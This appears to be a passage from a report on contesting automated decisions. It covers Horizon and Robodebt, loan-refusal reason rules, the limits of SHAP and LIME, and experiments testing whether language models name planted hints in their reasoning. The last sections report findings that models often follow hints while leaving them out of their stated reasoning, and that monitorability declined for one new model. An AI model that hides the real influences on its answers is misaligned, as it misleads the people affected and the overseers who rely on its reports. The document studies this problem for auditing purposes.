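A better version followed in March. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) reproduces the amendment, which would have abolished the presumption. Courts could still have accepted computer evidence that nobody challenged or could reasonably challenge, but otherwise they would have had to be reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. Lord Arbuthnot, a long-standing campaigner for the subpostmasters, cited a letter from the minister about the law in other countries. France, for example, requires proof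 that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, and Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols before anyone can rely on their output.

Baroness Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment, trusting the minister to pursue the matter through court rules and guidance for prosecutors. Lord Arbuthnot had met the minister and got the impression that she preferred to use the Criminal Procedure Rules. That would leave in place what he called, in Parallel Parliament's record, "the absurdity that computer evidence is held to be reliable".

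Changing the rules may not be enough. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *Minutes* (2026) record that in June 2026 the committee, which writes the rules, agreed that it could not determine whether expert evidence was admissible, because that was a matter for the common law. The presumption is also common law, so the committee would probably say the same about abolishing it. It could more easily write rules that help defendants obtain error logs. The committee's *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), which mostly took effect on 5 October, left the parts on hearsay and expert evidence unchanged. The presumption therefore still applies, more than a year and a half after the ministry stopped taking evidence.

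### Five ways to fail

Robodebt and Horizon failed in several ways, and each failure needs different evidence to expose it.

| Failure | Example | What the record shows | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong rule | Robodebt's averaging of income | The rule, correctly applied | The statute, legal advice |
| Wrong input | A transaction that Fujitsu staff inserted in error | An ordinary transaction | Fujitsu's records of remote access, the branch's own papers |
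| Faulty software | The Dalmellington bug | Four cash deliveries | The error log, the delivery paperwork |
| Incomplete disclosure | Prosecutions without the audit data | Only the part that the Post Office produced | A list of every log the system keeps, and an order to produce them |
| Undue deference | The presumption applied to Horizon | A shortfall that looks like proof | A requirement to prove reliability after a reasonable challenge |

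Better logging helps most with wrong inputs and faulty software, but it does not fix an unlawful rule. Incomplete disclosure and undue deference are failures by the people who handle the record afterwards, so a company could keep perfect logs and still cause both.

All five failures could occur in the invented loan refusal, and the trace would look the same in every case. The rule might be unlawful, the employment record might be wrong, or a bug might make the engine read an old debt ratio. The lender might hand over the trace but withhold a list of known bugs, and a judge might accept the trace because it came from a computer.

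Robodebt also shows that deference isn't inevitable. Tribunal members rejected averaging without needing to inspect any software, because they could see that an annual average is poor evidence of income in one fortnight. A court faced with a Horizon shortfall had no similar way to judge the figure without inspecting the software.

### Whether explicit rules and logs proved the errors

Supporters of rule-based systems can reply that Robodebt and Horizon are arguments for deterministic records, because people eventually proved these errors thanks to explicit rules and surviving logs.

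The reply is strong for Robodebt. Averaging was a single step that anyone could check with a calculator, and it was wrong for the same reason in every debt that relied on it. The government's records are also detailed enough for the 2026 settlement to sort people for compensation by whether their debts rested wholly on averaging, whether the government later recalculated those debts, and how much it recovered. Class members whose debts were wholly based on averaging, and who repaid some of the money, can receive A$1,750 without proving a loss. If a statistical model had estimated each debt from dozens of inputs, lawyers would have found it much harder to identify one error that everyone shared.

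The explicit rule made the error easy to prove, but that did little to stop the scheme, because officials still had to act on the proof. Government lawyers had questioned averaging before Robodebt began, and tribunals rejected it while the scheme was running, yet the scheme lasted more than four years.

The reply is weaker for Horizon, which had no short list of rules for a judge to read. The transaction log itself was in dispute, because bugs and remote access could both put false entries into it. The subpostmasters needed Fujitsu's error records and expert witnesses to show this, and they got the judgment almost 20 years after Horizon was introduced. Still, they could hardly have won without the error records.

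A comparison with Capture, accounting software that some branches used before Horizon, supports this. Lord Beamish, who has campaigned for its users, told the Lords that the program was faulty and relied on floppy disks that became corrupted. When he first raised the problem, the Post Office said it had no information about the system, and campaigners had to piece together how it worked from people who came forward. The government has agreed to pay compensation, but in March 2026 the first Capture conviction was only just reaching the Court of Appeal, where the Post Office was opposing the case. The convicted woman had died by then, and her elderly husband was still waiting for the outcome.

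## Refused loans: what attribution scores say about a decision

Unlike the subpostmasters, who had to sue to find out why Horizon showed shortfalls, a refused loan applicant in the United States has a right to reasons from the start. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender has 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must either state its specific reasons or tell her that she can request them. The statement must name the principal reasons, so the lender can't just report that she fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which regulates consumer lending, publishes the text of the rule in *§ 1002.9 Notifications*.

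The lender in the invented case must therefore name the inputs responsible for the refusal. Telling the applicant that she scored 0.34 and needed 0.50 isn't enough. The official commentary, CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, requires reasons that "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender can write "length of employment" without explaining how or why it counted against her, and the commentary states that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant.

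The reasons must also come from the stage at which she was refused. If a model passes her application and a loan officer then turns it down, the lender has to give the factors the officer reviewed, even if the model scored the same ones. The lender also can't give the "key factors" that lowered her credit score as its reasons, because those explain the score and not the lender's decision.

### Where the duty stands in late 2026

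The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) told lenders that they could not use a complex algorithm if it left them unable to give specific and accurate reasons for refusing a loan, and that not understanding their own model was no defence. A footnote on attribution scores warned that explanations computed after a decision only approximate the model, and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation, which may be impossible for less interpretable models.

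Circular 2023-03 (Federal Register, 2024) dealt with the CFPB's sample refusal form and its checklist of common reasons. A lender may not tick the closest reason if it isn't the real one. If a model refuses an applicant because of her profession, giving "insufficient projected income" as the reason would probably break the rule, even if the lender believes that the profession matters because of what it pays.

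The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. The bureau withdrew 67 documents that day, mainly because it now had a policy of not issuing guidance. According to *Federal Agency Interpretation*, by the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, the withdrawal notice did not dispute the content of any of them. The circulars never created the duty to give specific and accurate reasons, and the 2023 circular said that it was a statement of policy and imposed no legal requirements. The duty remains in the regulation and its commentary, and it applies whatever software the lender uses. Lenders no longer have the explicit warning about validating approximations, but a letter based on a bad approximation would still be inaccurate.

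The bureau did change Regulation B in April 2026. It removed liability for practices that have discriminatory effects without discriminatory intent, narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants, and restricted credit programs for disadvantaged groups (CFPB, *12 CFR Part 1002*). The changes took effect on 21 July (GAO, *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*, 2026). *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) describes a lawsuit that two community organisations filed on 29 October to overturn the changes. Neither the changes nor the lawsuit concerns the duty to give reasons.

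Some states are adding their own duties. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that from 1 January 2027 Colorado will require banks to show customers all the data that AI used to refuse them a loan and to give them a way to correct mistakes. The invented applicant would then see the figure of 10 months, whereas a federal notice could give only "length of employment".

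### From points to reasons

Lenders use reason codes, standard phrases that each stand for one factor. The simplest system to draw them from is a scorecard, which awards points for each factor and approves anyone whose total reaches a pass mark. Suppose the pass mark is 90:

| Factor | This applicant | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt ratio | 20 | 30 | 45 |
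| Months in job | 15 | 35 | 30 |
| Payment history | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Total | 60 | 90 | 100 |

The commentary describes two acceptable ways to choose the reasons. The lender can compare her with applicants who scored at or slightly above the pass mark. She is then 20 points short on months in her job and 10 short on debt, so months in her job is the main reason. The lender can instead compare her with all applicants. She is then 25 points short on debt and 15 short on months in her job, so debt is the main reason. The commentary also allows any other method whose results are substantially similar to those of either method.

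This hardly matters when there are only three factors, because the letter can list both. But if there are 20 factors and the letter has room for only four reasons, the comparison group can determine which reasons she sees.

A machine-learning model has no column of points, so lenders can use attribution scores instead. A program ranks the inputs that lowered the applicant's score and turns the top few into reason codes. Her attribution scores of −0.24 for debt and −0.15 for months in her job would become "debt ratio" and "length of employment". If a language model then writes the letter from these scores, it can add new mistakes.

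### LIME and Shapley values

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) makes many altered copies of an application and runs the model on each. It then fits a simple weighted sum of the inputs to the results, giving the most influence to the copies closest to the original. The weights in that sum are the attribution scores. The user chooses how quickly a copy's influence fades with distance, and different choices can produce different scores.

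Shapley values come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to divide a group's winnings fairly among its members. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee adapted the idea to machine learning in 2017 under the name SHAP, treating the inputs as the members and the model's output as the winnings.

The calculation needs a baseline, which is another application (or an average over many) to compare hers with. Start with the baseline and switch its inputs to the applicant's values one at a time, noting how much the output changes at each switch. The change from switching one input can depend on which inputs have already switched, so the method averages over every possible order:

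$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the score for input $i$, and $N$ is the set of all $n$ inputs. $S$ is any group of the other inputs, including the empty group. $v(S)$ is the model's output when the inputs in $S$ have the applicant's values and the rest keep the baseline's. The term in square brackets is the change in output from switching $i$ after everything in $S$ has switched. The fraction is the share of all possible switching orders in which exactly the inputs in $S$ come before $i$.

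Shapley values have four properties that most people would want from a fair division:

- The scores add up to the gap between the applicant's output and the baseline's.
- Two inputs that always make the same difference get the same score.
- An input that never makes a difference gets zero.
- If a model is the sum of two smaller models, its scores are the sums of theirs.

Shapley proved that no other formula has all four properties. On a scorecard, the Shapley value of a factor is the difference in points for that factor between the applicant and the comparison group, so the commentary's two methods differ only in which comparison group they use.

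The full calculation quickly requires too many model runs to be practical, because $n$ inputs have $2^n$ combinations. Nine inputs have 512, and the 21 inputs in the LendingClub experiment by AlMarri and colleagues have 2,097,152, so their 440 or so model calls per application covered at most about 0.02% of the combinations. If the baseline is an average over 100 past applicants, each combination takes 100 runs. Most programs therefore use a sample of the combinations. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026), an audit of language models that return probabilities without writing any text, used at most 512 combinations per case, so its scores were exact for inputs of up to nine words and estimates for longer ones.

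### One refusal, two baselines

Take a model that refuses only if debt is high and job tenure is short, as the lender's three-rule engine did. Its output is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. The applicant has high debt and short tenure. The table shows the model's output for every combination under two baselines:

| Inputs switched to the applicant's values | Baseline A: low debt, long tenure | Baseline B: high debt, long tenure |
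|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Debt only | 0 | 0 |
| Tenure only | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The two inputs can be switched in two orders, and each order counts for half. Under baseline A, switching debt first changes nothing, while switching it second changes the output from 0 to 1. Debt therefore scores 0.5, and so does tenure, for the same reason.

Baseline B has high debt, so switching debt never changes the output and debt scores 0. Switching tenure changes the output from 0 to 1 in either order, so tenure scores 1. The model, the applicant and the refusal are the same, yet the letter would list two reasons under baseline A and one under baseline B.

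The arithmetic is right both times. But an applicant who reads only "length of employment" will probably conclude, wrongly, that her debt didn't matter. The model would have approved her if her debt had been low, as a counterfactual test would show. The commentary forbids lenders to leave out a principal reason, yet its first method could give a lender a baseline like B if most people who barely pass have high debts and long tenure.

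Lenders can average over many baselines, but then the scores depend on which customers supply those baselines. Suppose 60% of approved customers have low debt and long tenure, 30% have high debt and long tenure, and 10% have low debt and short tenure. The applicant's debt then scores 0.40 and her tenure 0.60. If the lender starts approving more people with high debt and long tenure, her debt score falls even though her own file hasn't changed, because high debt now sets her apart from fewer approved customers.

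Two quite different models can produce identical scores. Under baseline A, debt and tenure also score 0.5 each with the lender's original two rules, either of which was enough for a refusal. The applicant can't tell from the scores whether she has to fix both problems or only one.

Another number can distinguish the two models. It is the output with both inputs switched, minus each of the two outputs with only one switched, plus the output with neither switched. The result is 1 for the model that needs both weaknesses and −1 for the model that needs only one. Delaunay tested measures of this kind on cases with known rules built in, and found that the results depended on the scale of the output. When a model is nearly certain, removing one of two redundant clues might lower its probability only from 0.989 to 0.943, but its log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) from 4.5 to 2.8. Using log-odds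 made it easier to recover rules in which either clue was enough, but harder to recover rules that needed both.

### When methods disagree

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Satyapriya Krishna, Tessa Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists, most of whom had seen explanation methods contradict each other in their own work. They then compared six methods, including LIME and SHAP, on tables, text and images. The methods often rated different inputs as most important or ranked the same ones differently. When the researchers asked practitioners to choose between conflicting explanations, many relied on personal habits, such as trusting the method they knew best.

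Attribution scores can disagree without any method having made a mistake, as baselines A and B show. It is more worrying when one method gives very different explanations for nearly identical cases. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) argues that this instability is unavoidable whenever a simple explanation stands in for a complex model. The amount of instability varies a lot, though. In *From Features to Actions*, Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026) trained two models to recognise IT jobs from job advertisements and measured how well the importance ranking held up when the data changed slightly. On a scale where 1 means an identical ranking, a simple logistic regression scored 0.86 and a small neural network 0.61.

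Mixing two people's data can also produce unrealistic inputs. If the applicant is 22 and the baseline customer has spent 25 years in one job, some combinations will describe a 22-year-old with 25 years of service. The model was never trained on such a person, so its output may be meaningless, but it is still included in the average. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) lists this sensitivity to unrealistic inputs among the standard criticisms of SHAP. The paper proposes pairing explanations with cards backed by mathematical guarantees, and develops one for counterfactual explanations of loan decisions. A card for Shapley values ought at least to name the baseline.

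### The impossibility theorems

Blair Bilodeau, Natasha Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved a more general limit in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. Their results cover methods whose scores add up to the gap from the baseline and combine linearly, as in the first and last of Shapley's four properties. If the model comes from a reasonably flexible family, such as neural networks, these scores may be no better than guessing for predicting how it behaves close to a particular case, for example whether slightly less debt would help.

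We can see why in a model with a single input, the debt ratio. Suppose a baseline customer with a ratio of 0.20 gets a score of 0.70, and the applicant, with a ratio of 0.45, gets 0.46. The attribution has to equal the difference between the two scores, so it must be −0.24, however the model scores the ratios in between.

In one model, the score falls steadily as debt rises, so cutting the ratio to 0.40 would raise her score. In another, the score is lowest at 0.40 and rises slightly by 0.45, so the same cut would lower her score. The attribution is −0.24 in both models. A similar pattern to the second appeared in the LendingClub experiment, where more debt raised one model's estimate of repayment when the ratio was already high.

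The theorems show what can go wrong with flexible models, but they don't show that SHAP usually misleads people. With a plain scorecard, the scores do reveal what a small change would do. Bilodeau and colleagues also note that once somebody has a precise question, such as what happens at a ratio of 0.40, running the model repeatedly on changed inputs can answer it better than a complicated attribution method. This is the counterfactual test again, and it takes far less computation than a full Shapley calculation.

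### The defence

Vela and Pellicer (2026) defend the use of SHAP in preparing evidence for courts in *Forensic-Oriented Intrusion Detection Using Synthetic Network Traffic Data and Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. They set three requirements for forensic use. An explanation must faithfully reflect how the model behaves, the same input must always produce the same explanation, and experts who don't know machine learning must be able to understand it. They conclude that SHAP meets all three.

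Their strongest argument is that they can calculate Shapley values exactly. Their system uses a model made of many decision trees to flag malicious network traffic, and a program called TreeExplainer can compute the values for such models without sampling. They also record every setting and keep the original evidence separate from anything derived from it, so another investigator can repeat the work.

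A lender could also archive the model, the applicant's inputs, the baseline data and the version of the SHAP software, so that a reviewer could recompute the −0.24 much as she would replay a rule trace. With a sampling method, she would also need the random seed. By this standard, Shapley values are better evidence than a language model's account of itself, which can't be checked against a formula.

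The claim of faithfulness is weaker. Vela and Pellicer support it with the mathematical properties of Shapley values, but scores calculated with baseline B have all of those properties too. A reviewer who repeated that calculation would get a score of 0 for debt every time, even though lower debt would have reversed the decision. Vela and Pellicer also found that the scores for three kinds of attack were consistent between real and artificial traffic. This is useful evidence of stability, but it doesn't show that an investigator would draw the right conclusion about why the model flagged a given connection. A model's owner can also make attribution scores misleading.

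*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* goes too far the other way in arguing that anyone who challenges a LIME or SHAP explanation is challenging an approximation built by a different system, not the model. That is true of LIME, which fits a substitute model. But exact Shapley values are calculated from the model's own outputs, so the applicant can prove it if the lender miscalculated them. Still, no step of the model's computation corresponds to −0.24, so she can't use that number to find where the model went wrong.

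### Whether a score can show that a decision was wrong

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that the usual explanation methods give the applicant very little basis for getting the refusal overturned. They start from the possibility that the refusal was wrong, whereas earlier research mostly looked at what a person could change to get a better result next time, assuming the refusal was right.

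The refusal could be wrong by the lender's own standards in two ways. The applicant might have repaid the loan. Or the model might have put her below the lender's threshold even though people with her true details repay often enough to pass it.

LIME might show that asking for a larger loan raised her chance of approval. That seems absurd, and she might present it as proof that the model is broken. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, even if her intuition is correct and LIME's formula fits closely, she has shown only that the model's estimate is wrong for somebody with similar details. Its estimate for her could still be right. They prove comparable limits for counterfactual explanations and for Anchors, a method that looks for a few facts sufficient to fix the decision for similar people. Most models are wrong for some applicants, so such evidence is weak grounds for reversing one refusal.

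The theorems don't cover Shapley values. A footnote rejects one version of them because that version relies heavily on the model's output for people very unlike the applicant, and so can't reliably reveal even an error in the model's output for people similar to the applicant.

Three other kinds of evidence would be better. The first is disagreement between equally good models. A lender that retrains its model with different random settings will get a slightly different model each time. If 40 out of 100 such models approve the applicant and 60 refuse her, at least 40 of them are wrong, whichever answer is right. If the lender has no good reason to prefer the model it used, the chance that this model misjudged her is at least about 40%. This also assumes that her data are correct.

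The second kind is wrong data. If she can prove that she has been in her job for 14 months, and the model approves her when the lender enters 14, the lender can't justify its refusal without questioning its own model. Freiesleben and colleagues would let people see their data and test a limited number of changes on the model. Colorado's law provides part of this by giving people access to their data and a right to have it corrected.

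The last kind is information missing from the model's inputs. The applicant might have a signed five-year employment contract, which makes 10 months in the job much less of a risk. A loan officer could take the contract into account, but a model given only the number of months can't.

The refusal letter still has some use. According to a Senate report quoted by the CFPB, reasons help people correct the mistake when a lender has acted on misinformation. The reason "length of employment" doesn't prove that the lender made a mistake, but an applicant who reads it knows to check the start date in her file. Under baseline B, nothing would prompt her to check the debt figure, even if it were wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues believe that European data protection law, the source of Europe's disputed right to an explanation, already entitles people to some of the stronger evidence. But all of that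 evidence holds lenders only to their own standards, so it won't help an applicant who complains that a 12-month rule is unfair.

### When the decision has many steps

An attribution score divides one output among its inputs, but an AI agent makes a series of choices, and a reviewer needs to know which one went wrong. Chaduvula and colleagues studied this problem with 50 simulated airline customer-service tasks, such as rebooking a flight. GPT-5, a language model, was given the log of each run but not told whether the agent had succeeded. It flagged violations of six requirements, including choosing the right tool and keeping an accurate picture of the situation.

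This log review produced a separate diagnosis for every run. It flagged a muddled picture of the situation in 53% of failed runs and 19% of successful ones. The researchers then trained a simple model to predict success from the flags and computed SHAP values for it. The values ranked the requirements sensibly by importance across all the runs, but couldn't show which requirement the agent had violated in a particular failed run.

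The comparison favoured the logs from the start because SHAP explained a substitute model rather than the agent, and its only inputs were flags that the log reviewer had already produced. The experiment therefore supports reading logs more strongly than it counts against attribution.

Even a correct attribution score can fail to reveal an earlier mistake. Suppose a loan agent misreads a payslip in its second step, recording 10 months in the job instead of 14, and refuses the applicant in its ninth. An attribution score for the refusal might correctly give most of the weight to months in the job, but a reviewer would have to look elsewhere for the misreading, which they could find by comparing the log with the payslip.

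A flag in a log doesn't show that the mistake caused the failure either. GPT-5 flagged poor recovery from errors in 68% of failed runs and 68% of successful ones, and it flagged incorrect use of tools more often in successful runs. The paper reports 22 failures and 28 successes, but the percentages also fit 19 and 31. To find out whether a flagged mistake caused a failure, a reviewer would have to correct it and run the rest of the task again.

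## Planted-hint experiments: does a model name what moved its answer?

A language model that refuses a loan can leave behind its chain of thought. To check whether that text names the real cause, a researcher has to know the real cause, and for an ordinary decision nobody does. Planted-hint experiments get round this by supplying a cause:

1. The researcher asks the model a question and records the answer.
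2. She asks again, adding a hint that points to a different answer.
3. She keeps only the cases where the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. She counts how often the model names the hint in its chain of thought.

The first three steps are a counterfactual test, and the fourth compares its result with the model's account. Suppose a model approves the loan applicant, then refuses her when the only change is an added note saying that the branch manager expects a refusal. If the model's reasoning covers her debt and her short time in the job but not the note, it omits the factor that changed the decision.

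### From 2023 to twelve open models

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, credits the design to Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023). They gave models reasoning tasks with a built-in bias, such as an answer attributed to an authority figure, or worked examples whose correct answers followed a positional pattern. The bias changed the models' answers, but the models rarely mentioned it.

Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) used six types of hint to test reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering. By Young's account, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where the hint had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. The chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer, so readers could not assume that a thorough-looking argument was candid.

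Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, ranging from undergraduate subjects to graduate-level science, once without a hint and once with each of six hints, for a total of 41,832 runs. Each hint pointed to a randomly chosen wrong answer.

Five of the hints added text to the question, and these moved the answer in 10,276 runs. The sixth, which put the target answer first in the list, moved only 186 answers, and Young left it out of the main results. Claude Sonnet 4 graded the reasoning in each of the 10,276 runs on whether the model had named the hint as a reason. It judged that models had done so in 69.7% of the runs overall, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models did not reliably name the hint more often.

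| What the hint told the model | How often models named it |
|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| Data tags attached to the question list this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grading system expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Somebody got this answer through unauthorised access to the answer key | 79.4% |

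Young suggests that training encourages models to flag rule-breaking, and that admitting deference to an expert may conflict with training to reason independently. Whatever the reason, the ranking is a problem for a lender because the two hints that models named least resemble ordinary influences in an office, such as a manager's opinion and an earlier decision on the same file.

DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this experiment, against 39% in the earlier one. Young's hints were more explicit, the model may have changed between experiments, and the two graders may have applied different standards, so neither figure should be read as the model's general rate.

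### What counts as naming a hint

*Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) isolates the effect of the grader by comparing three graders on the same 10,276 cases. A program that searched for 38 word patterns, such as "the professor suggested", gave a faithfulness rate of 74.4%. When a panel of three language models also judged the cases the program had missed, the rate rose to 82.6%. The third grader, Claude Sonnet 4, gave a rate of 69.7%.

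The graders disagreed mostly about cases where a model notes that the professor suggested B, analyses the chemistry, and reports that it also arrives at B. The word search counted this as naming the hint. Claude Sonnet 4 usually didn't, because the model presented its own analysis as the reason. For hints about a professor, the rate of naming the hint was 97.3% under the combined method and 53.9% under Claude Sonnet 4. The combined method alone accepted 883 such cases, and Claude Sonnet 4 alone accepted two.

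The choice of grader can also reverse a comparison between models. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models with the combined method, but seventh when Claude Sonnet 4 graded. OLMo-3.1-32B, from the research institute AI2, rose from ninth to third with the same change of grader.

Young considers both standards defensible, and no human graded the cases to decide between them. The better standard depends on what the reader wants. An investigator looking for leads only needs the model to mention the hint, because once she knows that the professor's opinion was in the prompt, she can remove it and rerun the model. A reader who wants to rely on the model's stated reasons needs the stricter standard. The model had switched to the hinted option, so "I also arrive at B" is probably a false account of how it got there.

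### The reasoning text and the answer

The lender may be able to read the model's reasoning, but a customer usually sees only the answer. Young searched the reasoning and the answers separately for words related to the hint. Averaged over the 12 models, these words appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts and 28.6% of the answers.

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) breaks this down for 10,506 cases in which a model gave the hinted answer:

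| Where the hint words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

The most extreme model was GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model. It used hint words in 93.0% of its reasoning texts and in none of its 819 answers.

These figures probably exaggerate how much the models concealed. The word search was crude, since the word "consistent" anywhere in the text counted as a match for the hint about an earlier conversation. The reasoning often ran to thousands of words or word fragments, so it had far more chances to match by accident than a short answer did. The prompt also told the model to select one answer, so giving only an answer isn't concealment. Even so, an auditor who has only the text sent to the customer lacks most of the text where a hint might be mentioned. A lender that wants to investigate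 its model's decisions should keep the reasoning as well.

None of these results covers a self-explanation that a loan officer requests after the decision. The model writes that explanation separately, so it could name hints more or less often there.

### Newer models

The strongest commercial models of late 2026 are harder to test this way because many show users only a summary of their reasoning. If the summary omits the hint, an outsider can't tell whether the full reasoning mentioned it.

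The developers can read the full text, and OpenAI publishes a related measure, monitorability, of how well an observer can detect what a model is doing from its reasoning. OpenAI has committed to reporting monitorability for new frontier reasoning models for as long as it remains an important part of the company's safety strategy. In September 2026 the company released the *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, its safety report on a new model. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the card as reporting "a substantial decrease" compared with previous models. Astra scored significantly lower than GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths.

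The Astra result isn't directly comparable with Young's percentages, because monitorability is related to the rate at which a model names hints but isn't the same measure. The result still counts against assuming that newer models will be more open about their reasons. In two of the families Young tested, DeepSeek and Qwen, the newer model named hints more often, but monitorability declined with Astra.

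### Incomplete or unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to treating every unnamed hint as a sign of unfaithful reasoning. They argue that any account in words leaves out most of a model's computation, so a chain of thought that omits the hint may be incomplete but still accurate in what it includes.

They first reproduced the usual result. With three small models and three types of hint, at least 80% of the chains of thought did not mention the hint that had changed the answer. They then replaced each of these chains of thought with three dots and asked the model for its answer again. If the answer changed, the original text had influenced it. The answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% with one combination of model and hint.

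A second experiment separated two routes by which a hint can act. It can affect the answer directly, or it can change the chain of thought, which then affects the answer. To measure the second route, the researchers took reasoning that the model had written with the hint in view but without naming it, and attached it to the original question with no hint:

$$\text{indirect effect}=p(x,c_h)-p(x,c)$$

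Here $p$ is the probability that the model gives the hinted answer, averaged over many questions. $x$ is the question without the hint, $c$ is the reasoning the model wrote for it, and $c_h$ is the reasoning it wrote with the hint included. The effect of hints about a professor was distinguishable from zero for all three models on all three sets of questions. The reasoning passed on part of the hint's influence even though it didn't contain the hint.

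In the loan case, the manager's note might lead the model to write a harsher passage about debt, and that passage might then lead to the refusal. The passage would be part of the cause, not an excuse invented afterwards. But whether we call the explanation the applicant receives incomplete or unfaithful, it omits the note, which is the fact she would most want to challenge.

Zaman and Srivastava also generated 128 chains of thought per question and estimated the chance that at least one of several would name the hint. With the professor hint and 16 chains, that chance was nearly 90% for one model and below 50% for the other two. Zaman and Srivastava take the increase with more chains as evidence that the model's reasoning included the hint and that a single chain had left it out.

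This inference is weak. If a model names a hint in only 10% of independent attempts, the chance of at least one mention in 16 is 81%. Zaman and Srivastava reply that two other types of hint showed almost no increase in the small models, which they would not expect if mentions occurred at random. But a model that almost never names a hint would produce the same result. The experiment is more useful as practical advice, since an investigator who reruns a decision several times and reads all the reasoning may find an influence missing from the first run's reasoning.

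### Tasks that need the reasoning

The hints described so far are easy to use. A model can read "the answer is B" and choose B without working anything out, so it has no need to write about the hint. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, studied hints that are harder to use in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025).

METR began by noting that in earlier tests whose hints pointed to the right answer, the model might have reached that answer without the hint. It ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet twice on the same science questions with no hint, and on the second run the model correctly answered 16 of the 52 questions it had got wrong on the first. A researcher who had added a hint before the second run would have attributed all 16 changes to the hint and called the model unfaithful for not mentioning it. Young's hints pointed to wrong answers, which makes this mistake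 less likely but doesn't rule it out.

To prevent lucky guesses, METR used maths problems with whole-number answers and kept only those that a model had failed in all 10 attempts. It wrote 131 clues, some of which stated the answer and some of which required a calculation. METR also tested whether each model could decode each clue without writing any reasoning.

METR examined 21,272 runs with clues that a model could not decode without writing out its steps, and found only three in which the model plausibly neither showed its steps nor mentioned the clue. Dhoot replicated similar work by other researchers and found the same split across 11 models. The models followed simple hints without naming them at well above the baseline rate, but followed hints that needed computation at close to the baseline rate.

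METR's standard was looser than the one in the earlier experiments. A model passed if it showed every major step from the clue to the answer, even if it gave a false source for the numbers. In METR's example, a model passes by working out a sum correctly, although it attributes the sum to a dream. When METR counted only explicit mentions of the clue, models were unreliable even with complex clues. METR also used an unnatural prompt to push the models into using the clues, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet otherwise tended to ignore them.

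METR also gave the reasoning, without the clue, to another model and asked whether the first model had used a clue. This detector correctly identified 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and 96.2% of those that didn't. It did almost as well on the simplest clues. The runs without clues involved easier problems, though, which may have helped the detector tell the two groups apart.

A loan refusal would be much harder to check this way. When a model gives the answer to a hard maths problem without solving it, the gap in its reasoning is easy to see. But a model that refuses the applicant because of her postcode can give a good argument about debt and job tenure, with no detectable gap. METR warns that simple influences, such as taking a protected characteristic into account when reviewing a CV, may not appear in the chain of thought. Its results are therefore much more reassuring about an agent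 that has to plan a theft in several steps than about a lender's model that discriminates.

### What silence is worth

Suppose the applicant suspects that her postcode led to the refusal, and the lender replies that the model's explanation never mentioned it. The reply is stronger evidence the more often the model's explanations mention such a factor when it does affect the decision.

This example assumes that the postcode mattered in 100 of 200 refusals and that the model never names a factor that played no part. Before anybody reads the reasoning, the chance that the postcode mattered in a given refusal is therefore 50%. If the model names the postcode in 25 of the 100 cases where it mattered, it doesn't mention it in the other 75, or in any of the 100 cases where it didn't matter. The postcode therefore mattered in 75 of the 175 cases where the model doesn't mention it, so the lender's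 reply lowers the chance only from 50% to 43%.

If the model names such factors 90% of the time, it is silent in only 10 of the 100 cases where the postcode mattered. The chance falls to 10 in 110, or 9%. In general, if $p$ is the chance beforehand and $r$ is the rate at which the model names factors that mattered, the chance after silence is:

$$\frac{p(1-r)}{1-pr}$$

The table applies this to the measured rates, starting from 50% each time:

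| Measured rate | Chance that the factor mattered, given silence |
|---|---|
| 25%: Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Chen and colleagues) | 43% |
| 39%: DeepSeek-R1 (Chen and colleagues) | 38% |
| 69.7%: 12 models, stricter grader (Young) | 23% |
| 74.8%: DeepSeek-R1 (Young) | 20% |
| 82.6%: 12 models, combined method (Young) | 15% |
| 89.9%: DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale (Young) | 9% |

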